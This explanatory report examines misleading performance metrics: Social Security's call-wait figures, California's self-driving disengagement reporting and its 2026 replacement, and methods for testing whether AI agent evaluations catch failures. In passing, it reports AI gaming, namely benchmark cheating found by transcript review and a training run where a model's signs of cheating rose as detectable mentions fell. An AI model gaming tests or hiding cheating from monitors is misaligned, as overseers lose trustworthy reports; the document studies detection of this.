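The dispute continued because the auditors' recalculation settled only whether the average speed of answer was accurate, while Warren's complaint was mainly about whether it was a good measure of waiting. The auditors did not say whether it was, which an auditor would have to be explicitly asked to assess. They did publish the hold and callback times that readers needed to judge this for themselves, and they listed the metrics that the agency had removed from its website.

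The agency did not record the wait it estimated for callers who accepted a callback, so nobody could check whether callbacks came on time. It also had no figure for the median wait. Because the agency counted callbacks as zero wait and they made up 72% of answered calls, the median would probably have been zero.

### What changed in 2026

The agency kept the metric and reported much lower figures, but it compared them with a different baseline each time.

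| Announced in 2026 | New figure | Baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Under 5 minutes in May | 42 minutes, the worst month of fiscal year 2024 | 89% |
| August | 0.6 minutes in July | 34 minutes "in fiscal year 2024" | 98% |
| October | 5.6 minutes for fiscal year 2026 | 28 minutes for fiscal year 2024 | Almost 80% |

The June figures come from the Social Security Administration's *SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (2026). The 42 minutes was the average for November 2023. By September 2024, before Bisignano took office, the average had fallen to 12 minutes, and the reduction from that level is about 60%. The August figures come from a press release by the Social Security Administration (2026). The 34 minutes in that release matches the average for only the first seven months of fiscal year 2024, according to the table sent to Collins. The October comparison, reported in *Social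 Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), is the soundest because it compares one full year with another.

Callbacks also complicate all three comparisons. Richtman (2026), who heads an advocacy group for Social Security beneficiaries, told Congress that the agency introduced the callback option in 2024. If so, everyone who reached an employee in November 2023 had to hold, and their full wait counted. By 2026, the agency may have been counting most callers' waits as zero. Part of the fall would then come from how it counts callbacks, even if nobody reached an employee sooner.

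Richtman also said that no callback waits had been published since the audit's figure for September 2025. At the June hearing, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks were still counted as zero wait time and said they generally came within 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. If he was right, and about 72% of answered calls were still callbacks, the average total wait was at most about 27 minutes. That would be much shorter than the earlier hour and a half, but still more than five times the official figure.

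July's average of 0.6 minutes is even harder to interpret. It could mean that employees answered almost everyone within a minute or, for example, that 10% of callers held for six minutes and the other 90% accepted a callback, however long the callback took. The share of callbacks and the average wait for them would distinguish these cases, and the agency was already tracking both in 2025.

The average speed of answer is also an official target. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* sets the target at 6 minutes for fiscal year 2026, which the agency met, and 3 minutes for 2027. The agency can reach 3 minutes by answering calls faster or by persuading more people to accept the first callback it offers.

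## Self-driving cars: California's disengagement reports and their replacement

For years, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report every "disengagement" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues their permits. A disengagement was roughly an occasion when the car stopped driving itself because of a fault or a danger. Readers divided a company's miles by its disengagements and treated the result as a measure of how good its cars were. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled.

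### What counted as a disengagement

The definition came from the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. A disengagement was a deactivation of the car's autonomous mode in one of these circumstances:

- Someone or something detects a failure of the autonomous technology.
- The car has a test driver, and safe operation requires the driver to take "immediate manual control".
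- The car has no driver, and the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires the deactivation.

The rule did not specify who decided whether safety required a takeover. The company testing the car employed the driver, kept the logs and wrote the report, so in practice it made that decision. A driver who takes over near a school crossing may have prevented an accident or may just have been careful, and two companies with identical recordings could classify the event differently.

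The reports covered only autonomous driving on public roads, not on test tracks or in simulations. Each annual report listed the type of road, the cause and who initiated each disengagement, but gave only each car's total miles per month, so nobody could calculate separate rates for motorways and city streets. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 on motorways. If the company raises the motorway share of its testing from 50% to 90%, its average rises from about 1,800 miles per disengagement to about 5,300 without any change to its software.

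### Why a cautious company could rank lower

Miles per disengagement was easy to use in public rankings because the reports listed every company's miles and disengagements, and there was little else to compare. Serious crashes are too rare to rank companies by. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies across the United States had reported only seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths since 2021.

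Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles and meet 50 difficult situations. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and they do so all 50 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks imminent. They take over 10 times, and the car handles 39 of the other situations safely but hits a parked van in the last. The first company has 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 10,000. The collision appears in a separate crash report, so an overseer who used miles per disengagement to judge how safely the companies test would rank the riskier one far ahead.

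The cautious company could leave out takeovers that turned out to be unnecessary, but its score would then depend on how generously it judged itself.

Every disengagement also counted equally. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that a diagnostic check could register a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. This false alarm shut the system down, and the shutdown caused the crash. In a count of disengagements, this event adds one, the same as a driver calmly taking the wheel on an empty road.

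### Commercial service was outside the reports

The largest gap was that the DMV required disengagement reports only for cars operating under testing permits. A company needs a deployment permit to charge passengers for rides, so when it moved cars from testing to commercial service, it no longer had to report their disengagements.

The disengagement reports, which cover only test driving, probably covered less than half of all self-driving in California. Companies drove just over 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which runs a commercial driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. Waymo's total may include some testing, but even if it had driven all 9 million test miles itself, they would amount to only about 40% of its average year.

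Cars that stopped in traffic were the most visible failures missing from the reports. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about self-driving cars that had blocked lanes for minutes or hours. It argued that these calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911.

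The California State Assembly reports that the DMV learned of such stops only through social media and the news. A regulator that relies on these sources is much more likely to hear about a car blocking a busy junction at noon than one blocking a side street at 3 a.m. The DMV could also only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so when cars from the company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours.

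### Why the DMV dropped disengagements

The California DMV's draft regulations of December 2025 removed disengagement reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the decision. Companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports, arguing that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures capture similar situations. They said disengagements have the weakest connection to safety of the three, because drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV agreed and concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

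According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, consumer advocates and local transport agencies had also attended a hearing in June 2025, but the department attributes this decision to the industry's comments.

The old rule required companies to report only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, although the California DMV describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies didn't have to report a driver switching to manual control at the end of a shift. They had a good argument against counting such routine takeovers, but the rule already excluded them. Companies may have reported more than they had to because it was hard to tell which takeovers were needed for safety, but a clearer definition could have addressed that.

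Excluding precautionary takeovers can also discard useful evidence. Some are unnecessary, but when one prevents a crash, it may be the only sign that the car was about to make a mistake.

The DMV accepted several other industry objections. It dropped a requirement to explain the causes of every hard braking event, which companies said would take too much manual work. It also changed the reports on immobilised commercial cars from monthly to quarterly.

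### The definitions adopted in 2026

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the testing rules, and a companion order of the same name covers commercial deployment. Both use an industry scale of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person's help in the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car can do so anywhere.

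| Report | What counts | Testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Monthly, for cars without a driver | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
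| Hard braking | The automated system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly, for all test cars | No regular report |
| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports, whichever permit they hold.

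The full name of the first category is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing a destination. A failure counts even if it only degrades the system's driving. Companies must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

Hard braking has the clearest definition because a computer can apply it without human judgement. The thresholds are a speed loss of 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and a deceleration of 5 m/s² (roughly half the acceleration due to gravity). Braking at just over 5 m/s² therefore has to last about 0.6 seconds to qualify.

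The measure is relevant because self-driving cars often get hit from behind. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023, NHTSA investigated Cruise over complaints of inappropriate hard braking, and it closed the case after a software recall.

Hard braking can also be good driving, as when a child runs into the road. The DMV said it had changed its thresholds partly to avoid counting such manoeuvres. Companies must list the kind of object that triggered the braking, including "no recognized object", so analysts can separate real hazards from imaginary ones. However, the count omits cases where a car fails to brake for a hazard, and the rule excludes slower city streets and commercial service.

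The rules also don't fix the problem with road types, because companies must give coordinates for each test failure but still report miles only as totals for each car.

In commercial service, the system failures that companies must report include only takeovers by a person in the driver's seat. A driverless taxi has no such person, so it can have no reportable system failures, however badly its software performs. A legislator could reasonably conclude otherwise from the Assembly's briefing, which lists system failures among the reports required under both testing and deployment permits. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules don't change robotaxi companies' separate obligations to the Public Utilities Commission.

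The DMV will use the test reports when it decides on permits. For an ordinary car, a company needs at least 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one. Even if the system has no failures over that distance, its true failure rate could be as high as about one every 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

### Three situations under the old and new rules

| Situation | Old rule, for test cars | 2026 rules |
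|---|---|---|
| A remote worker advises a stopped driverless car, which then drives on | Not counted unless the autonomous mode was deactivated for a failure or for safety | Apparently not counted |
| A test driver takes over, and engineers find no fault | Counted if the company judged that safety required it | Not counted, unless the company treats poor driving as a malfunction |
| A car makes an error that it never detects | Counted if a test driver noticed and took over for safety | Counted as a system failure only if a test driver takes over and the company finds a malfunction |

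**Advice from a remote worker.** Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a traffic lane because it can't tell whether a construction worker is waving it through. After 15 minutes, a remote assistant confirms the route and the car drives on. Under the California DMV's definitions, a remote assistant gives a car information or advice, while a remote driver steers or brakes it in real time. This stop doesn't count as an immobilisation because nobody retrieved or drove the car. The stop would have counted if a remote driver had moved the car, even after only one minute.

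Whether a stop counts as an immobilisation therefore depends on how it ends, not how long it lasts. A company could report fewer immobilisations by using remote advice instead of remote driving, even if its cars blocked traffic for just as long.

The reporting requirements make this less certain. They list ways a company may have moved an immobilised car, including a "command issued by the remote assistant". Some companies may therefore report stops that others leave out, unless the DMV clarifies the rule. Commercial operators also report immobilisations only "after receipt of notice", and the rule doesn't specify whose notice.

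A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic signals out of action, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The Assembly cites this as an example of immobilisation, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any that did so without someone driving them would fall outside the definition. But a car that activists disable by putting a traffic cone on its hood, as some did in 2023, counts if staff have to collect it. Counting such cars makes sense if the DMV wants to know how often cars block streets, but less sense if it wants to know how good their software is.

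Companies must describe their remote assistance in permit applications, but the regular reports don't include how often cars use it, so readers also can't tell from the reports how independently the cars drive. If two fleets each drove 100,000 miles without an immobilisation, their reports would look the same even if one fleet requested advice 10 times and the other 5,000 times. OpenAI's figures for research tasks separated unaided successes from those that needed help. The equivalent for cars would be remote assistance sessions per 1,000 miles, along with the total time that cars spent stopped in traffic lanes.

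Suppose a test car drifts towards a cyclist, the driver takes over, and engineers then find that every sensor and program worked as designed. Whether the takeover counts as a disengagement depends on how the company interprets "malfunction", because software can misjudge a cyclist without any part of it being broken. The DMV's list of causes includes weather and other road users' actions, which supports a broad reading. A company that reads the definition narrowly could leave out most errors of judgement.

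The ban on using simulations to excuse failures doesn't help here, since it applies only to events that the company has already classed as system failures. The old rule also relied on the company's judgement, but the company had to judge whether the takeover was needed for safety, which is closer to what the public wants to know. If companies had to report all takeovers alongside the number they attributed to malfunctions, outsiders could at least see how many takeovers the companies had excluded.

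Suppose a car misreads a temporary sign and drives at normal speed into a closed lane without detecting its error. This is the driving equivalent of a coding agent's silent semantic failure. A test driver may notice and take over, but a driverless car may continue until it hits something or gets stuck.

The 2026 rules add one way to detect failures that doesn't depend on the company or the car. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. Officers see only a small part of the driving, so the number of notices will depend partly on where they patrol, much as the number of arrests does.

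A Cruise crash shows how little the other measures might reveal. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. If the car had stayed in the lane until staff collected it, the event would have counted as an immobilisation under the 2026 definition. Moving off was far worse, but would not by itself have counted. The crash report would still have recorded the collision, though its value depends on the company's honesty. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

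### Comparing the old and new figures

Miles per system failure will probably be much higher than miles per disengagement, even for the same cars. If a company has 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles and attributes 10 of them to malfunctions, its figure rises from 2,000 miles to 10,000. The DMV renamed the metric when it changed the rule, so the change is visible, but a company could still describe both figures as "miles between failures" and appear to have improved fivefold.

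Driverless test cars further complicate the comparison. Companies used to report these cars' disengagements in the same kind of report as those of cars with test drivers, but now report their immobilisations instead. Adding the two new counts would not recreate the old one, because neither includes precautionary takeovers or remote advice.

The record may also have a gap. The last full reporting year for disengagements ended on 30 November 2025, and the new testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the new reports began in late August 2026, which leaves nearly nine months of testing covered by neither kind of report unless the DMV collected figures for that period.

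Companies report miles and crashes both before and after the change, so crashes per mile can be compared across the two periods, at least for minor collisions. Comparing the other measures would require counting the same months under both definitions. Some companies will already have to count system failures, because an application for a driverless testing permit must include the previous year's total. They could also count disengagements in the same logs and publish both numbers. If a company doesn't publish both, outsiders could attempt a rougher conversion using the plain-language description of each disengagement in its old reports.

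## Tests that show whether a metric measures failure

An overseer who receives a new metric, as California's DMV has, can test it before relying on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends first deciding whether a claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't, and then stating the claim explicitly. "The company reversed 3% of the agent's refunds within a month" concerns a criterion, and the overseer can check it against the company's accounts. "The agent handles refunds properly" concerns a construct, so testing it takes several kinds of evidence, and each of the checks below misses something.

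### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test applies a metric to cases where the right result is already known. In the easiest version, which doesn't need an agent, someone invents records of terrible performance and scores them using the metric's definition.

| Metric | Invented records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security's average speed of answer | Every caller accepts the first callback offer and waits two hours | 0 minutes |
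| Fin's deflection rate | Every customer tells Fin that its answer was useless, then leaves | 100% |
| Submit rate for coding agents | Every patch adds one blank line and fixes nothing | 100% |
| Miles per disengagement | The car hits something in every difficult situation, but it detects no fault and its driver never takes over | No disengagements |

These records get the best possible score on all four metrics. The test takes about an hour and would have exposed each problem before anyone collected real data. The test doesn't show how often such cases occur, and a metric that fails it may still be useful for another purpose. For example, the deflection rate counts conversations that staff didn't have to take.

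If the metric scores an agent's work, the tester can run three scripted agents through the scoring:

1. An agent that does nothing, like the one that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.
2. An agent that submits a correct solution to every task.
3. An agent that submits the same solutions with planted errors.

If the inactive agent scores higher than the one with the correct solutions, the scale is probably reversed. This can happen when a log records a failure as 1 and the dashboard treats 1 as a success.

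The second agent should submit more than one correct solution per task. On SWE-bench, testing only the developers' patch reveals little about the scoring, because the hidden tests were designed to pass with it. An independently written fix with a different function name would have failed the test that required `get_annotation` and revealed the fault.

The third agent shows what share of failures the scoring catches. A company could take 100 refunds that experts have confirmed are correct, change the amount in half of them and the recipient in the other half, and count how many of each kind the scoring rejects. Separate counts are needed because scoring that rejects every wrong recipient may still accept most wrong amounts. When Zhang and colleagues tested τ²-bench this way, the scoring on 33 tasks caught only about half of the wrong versions.

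Caban gives the example of a scoring rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to "What is the capital of France?" The rule accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so the fault shows up when someone plants a wrong answer like this one, not when they rerun the rule on the same answers.

Known-answer tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to plant. Planted errors also tend to be cruder than an agent's real ones, so a detector may catch 90% of the planted errors but far fewer of the agent's own. Finding failures that nobody anticipated requires examining the agent's real work.

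### Auditing a random sample

An audit compares the metric with a better criterion, usually careful human review. Silent failures are recorded as successes, so the audit should include a random sample of recorded successes. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the recorded verdict. The audit should also include a separate sample of cases that the detector couldn't settle.

Suppose reviewers examine 300 recorded successes and find no failures. The true failure rate among the successes, p, could still be above zero. The chance of drawing 300 sound cases in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n cases with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. With one failure in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three, to about 2.6%.

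At ten minutes a case, this audit of 300 cases takes 50 hours. At the refund company from the first example, a fifth of the refunds that the agent reported as complete were wrong, so reviewers would find about 60 errors. The company could then estimate that the true error rate is between roughly 16% and 24%.

Random audits are a poor way to find very rare failures. Showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 causes serious damage would take about 30,000 reviews that find none. A company is more likely to find these failures if it reviews a larger share of the riskiest cases, such as the largest refunds. It can then give each of those cases less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

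The 1% limit also holds only if reviewers notice every failure in the sample. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2%. The cases must also be independent, and the result applies only to the period sampled. If the vendor replaces the underlying model the next day, the company needs a new audit.

A sample of runs is enough to estimate a failure rate, but removing every bad run requires searching all of them. NIST had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, so it used AI reviewers, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes.

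AI reviewers need auditing too. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to automated testing. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends using human judgements on a representative sample to check AI judges and the tools that scan transcripts for cheating. It also advises against reporting results on the same data used to adjust a model's prompts and settings. Companies should follow the same rule with an AI judge, because a prompt tuned on 100 audited cases will probably look better on those cases than on new ones.

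### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Once a company knows how often its detector is wrong, it can correct the measured failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound runs that it does not flag.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,600 runs are failures, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 50 of the 100 failures and 30 of the other 1,500 runs. The dashboard shows 80 failures, or 5%, while the true rate is 6.25%. The two rates are fairly close only because the missed failures and false alarms partly cancel.

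An overseer who sees only the 5% can recover the true rate with this formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.48, or 6.25%.

Now suppose an update makes the agent's failures harder to spot, and sensitivity drops to 0.25. The agent still fails 100 times, but the detector flags 25 of those failures and the same 30 sound runs. The rate on the dashboard falls from 5% to 3.4%, although the agent is no better. If the company keeps using the old sensitivity in its formula, the corrected rate falls further, from 6.25% to 3.0%, and failures appear to have halved. A real detector can lose sensitivity like this, as shown by Google's training run, in which words about cheating became rarer while signs of cheating increased. A company should therefore measure sensitivity again whenever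 the agent, the detector or the mix of tasks changes.

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of known failures, either found in an audit or planted deliberately. With only 50 known failures, a sensitivity estimate of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.64. In the example, that uncertainty alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 8.8%.

The formula can't give a reliable rate if the detector flags failures hardly more often than it flags sound work. In Im's experiment, the AI judge flagged 4.4% of episodes as failures. According to the human labels, it wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. Adding the first error and subtracting the second gives a true failure rate of 42.5%, close to the 46.6% from the database comparison. These figures imply a sensitivity of only about 0.06 and a specificity of about 0.97, so the formula would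 divide one very small number by another. If the specificity were one percentage point lower, the corrected rate would be 14% instead of 43%.

The calculation that gave 42.5% is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests for improving results from AI judges. The judge scores every case, people score a random sample, and the average difference between their scores on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall rate. This method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It is most useful when the judge is fairly good, because the corrected figure is then more precise than one based on the human sample alone. Im's judge was so weak that it would have added almost no precision to an estimate from the 120 human labels.

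### Recomputing the result under several definitions

A count can be accurate and still use a definition of failure that doesn't suit the decision it informs. One safeguard is to list every defensible definition, recompute the result under each, and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose the refund company is considering a rival agent. On the same 1,000 requests, the rival crashes on 20, escalates 150, gets 90 wrong and handles 740 correctly.

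| What counts as failure | Current agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 4% | 2% |
| Crashed or escalated | 10% | 17% |
| Crashed or wrong | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong, among tasks reported as complete | 20% | 10.8% |
| Anything other than finishing correctly alone | 28% | 26% |

The rival wins on four definitions and loses on one, but several of the definitions overlap, so counting wins is a bad way to choose. It is more useful to work out when the current agent would be the better choice. If every crash or escalation takes one unit of staff time and every wrong refund is as bad as losing w units, the current agent's total is 100 + 180w and the rival's is 170 + 90w. The rival's total is lower whenever w is above about 0.8. Almost any company would consider a wrong refund at least as bad as an escalation, so it should prefer the rival unless it has no staff to take the extra escalations.

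The weights in a composite score should be tested the same way. Rabanser and colleagues give low-, medium- and high-severity breaches weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a breach times the average severity. An agent with low-severity breaches on 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and one with high-severity breaches on 2% of tasks scores 0.98, so the second looks slightly safer. If a low-severity breach had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the first agent would score 0.999 and look much safer. An overseer who can't say which weight is right shouldn't use the score to choose between these agents.

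If the results disagree badly, the overseer needs other evidence. For example, METR could not draw a conclusion from the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because they were too far apart.

Recomputing a metric under another definition takes little work if the company has kept records of individual events. Without them, it may be impossible. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the agent's work and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version and settings.

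Someone also has to decide which definitions are reasonable, and a vendor could choose five that all favour its product, so the company should write its list before it sees any results. The larger limitation is that every definition uses the same log. If the log marks wrong refunds as correct, the last three rows of the table will all be too low.

### Agreement between raters

Audits and corrections both rely on people or AI judges to decide which runs failed. Having two of them judge the same cases independently shows whether the question is clear enough to answer consistently.

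The share of cases on which two reviewers agree is hard to interpret when failures are rare. Suppose the reviewers judge 100 runs and each marks five as failures, with only two in common. They agree on 94% of the runs, but they would have agreed on about 90.5% if each had picked five runs at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

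Cohen's kappa works only for one fixed pair of raters, because it estimates chance agreement from the habits of those two people. Caban sets out which statistic fits which arrangement:

| Who rates | Type of rating | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two raters on every case | Categories, such as pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters on every case | Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
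| The same two raters on every case | Continuous measurements | Intraclass correlation |
| Three or more raters per case, always the same number | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters per case, always the same number | Ordered scores or continuous measurements | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A varying number of raters, or missing ratings | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |

On ordered scores, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can account for the size of the disagreement. None of these statistics applies when one AI judge scores the same case several times, because there is no second rater and the repeated scores measure only whether the judge is consistent with itself.

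Caban also proposes minimum values of alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether an agent is deployed or complies with a rule. The first comes from Krippendorff, who also treats 0.80 as the level for reliable conclusions. Caban himself suggests linking these levels to particular decisions about AI, and he warns that people may treat meeting the thresholds as a formality.

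Lowering the threshold for agreement doesn't help if raters can't reach it. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). He concludes that nobody had defined the quality being rated well enough to measure it. A company whose raters disagree like this could replace "Did the agent handle this well?" with narrower questions, such as whether the agent checked the customer's identity and sent the right amount.

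Using more AI judges doesn't guarantee better agreement with people. In another study that Caban cites, a group of three models had a kappa of 0.43 with human labels, while a single small model had 0.57. Two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. A search for matching text had a kappa of 0.05, hardly better than chance.

### Caban's survey and three-layer model

Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents, AI judges and related topics to see how often researchers report agreement properly. Of these, 26 (47%) gave no statistic that corrects for chance. Only 11 used a suitable statistic and explained the choice. He classed the reporting in the other 44 (80%) as missing, unsuitable or incomplete.

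The 80% includes five papers that didn't rate anything and so had no agreement to report. Without them, the share is 78%. Caban also chose papers to illustrate different kinds of mistake, so the share isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Caban then had three AI models classify the same papers. The four raters agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether the paper used it correctly (0.55, below his own minimum for exploratory work). Individual raters found a problem in anywhere from 61% to 84% of the papers. Of the quotations that the models gave as evidence, Caban could not find 8% to 10% in the papers the models attributed them to.

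He therefore relies mainly on the 26 papers with no statistic. That count is reproducible, but not every missing statistic is an error. The 26 include the five papers that rated nothing, as well as τ-bench and SWE-bench, which score agents with fixed rules and so have no agreement between raters to measure. Those two benchmarks need known-answer tests and audits instead.

In the same paper, Caban models how errors combine in a test of agents. V₁ is how well the tasks reflect the construct, V₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how valid the scoring is. Each runs from 0 to 1, and Caban proposes that the whole test's validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the limit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42. He suggests that nobody should use a test at or below 0.5 for an important decision without independent validation.

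Caban calls the model heuristic and says he hasn't proved it. The model assumes that the failures at each stage are independent. He says this assumption could fail if the same company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results. Their shared biases could then make the true validity lower than separate estimates suggest.

Dependence between faults can also make the share of sound tasks higher than the product of the V values. If each V is the share of 100 tasks without a fault at that stage, about 42 tasks are sound throughout when the faults are independent, 70 when they all fall on the same tasks, and only 25 when they never overlap. The product is therefore an upper limit only if the faults are independent or overlap less than chance would predict. Errors can also cancel out in the final score, as when a benchmark gives an inactive agent undeserved credit and marks other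 agents' correct work as wrong.

The product's meaning is also unclear, because its three factors are different kinds of quantity. Caban defines the first as a similarity between two sets of tasks, the second as a correlation between simulated and real results, and the third as a coefficient of agreement. In practice he often has to substitute whatever figures other researchers have published.

Caban's entry for τ-bench covers the retail tasks, but its V₁ of 0.62 comes from the airline tasks, where the inactive agent passed 38%. On the retail tasks that agent passed only 6%, which would make V₁ 0.94. Using that value with his V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English would raise the product of the first two factors from 0.55 to 0.83. He leaves V₃ blank for this benchmark, so he doesn't calculate an overall figure.

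The model is still a useful reminder to check every stage of a test. An overseer who finds that the judge is excellent shouldn't assume that the tasks and simulated customers are too. But the evidence doesn't support combining the three checks into one number and comparing it with a cut-off.

### What reviewers and standards bodies recommend

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and recommend analysing the errors that a test records. If the failures correlate with something other than the ability the test is meant to measure, the test needs changing. An auditor could sort an agent's failures by the customer's language, the length of the request or the format of the answer. If the agent fails mainly when it must reply in a rigid format, the test may be measuring formatting more than competence. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing such side skills separately.

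Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These shares are approximate, since two people reviewed 46 of the papers and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The review covered only papers from leading conferences, so it left out benchmarks that companies release themselves.

NIST also says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". In January 2026 it asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also wanted comments from people who use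 test results when buying or deploying systems.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to qualify claims and its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because they show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

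Repeated runs can't make up for too few tasks. If an agent solves the same 35 of 50 tasks on every run, its score on those tasks is exactly 70%. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample of the work it will do, its success rate on that wider work could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. To address this problem, NIST's AI 800-3 uses statistical models to estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test and to show how much of the variation comes from differences in difficulty. It applies the method to 22 models on three benchmarks.

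Other NIST documents cover decisions that a benchmark can't settle. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's own objectives, which suits a company whose work doesn't resemble any public test. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, covers systems already in use. In November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment, on uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do.

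The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. It leaves agent tests largely to other documents, although it says many of its practices apply to those tests too. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what an overseer most needs.

### Whether the checks improve decisions

There is good evidence that these checks change a metric's results. The failure rate in Im's experiment rose from 4.4% to above 40% with human labels. According to Princeton University's comment, removing tasks with known grading errors also improved almost every agent's predictability score.

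Audits led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified and later withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and led Sierra to correct τ-bench. An audit of just 30 randomly chosen tasks would probably have stopped OpenAI from recommending SWE-bench Pro, because about nine of them would have been broken.

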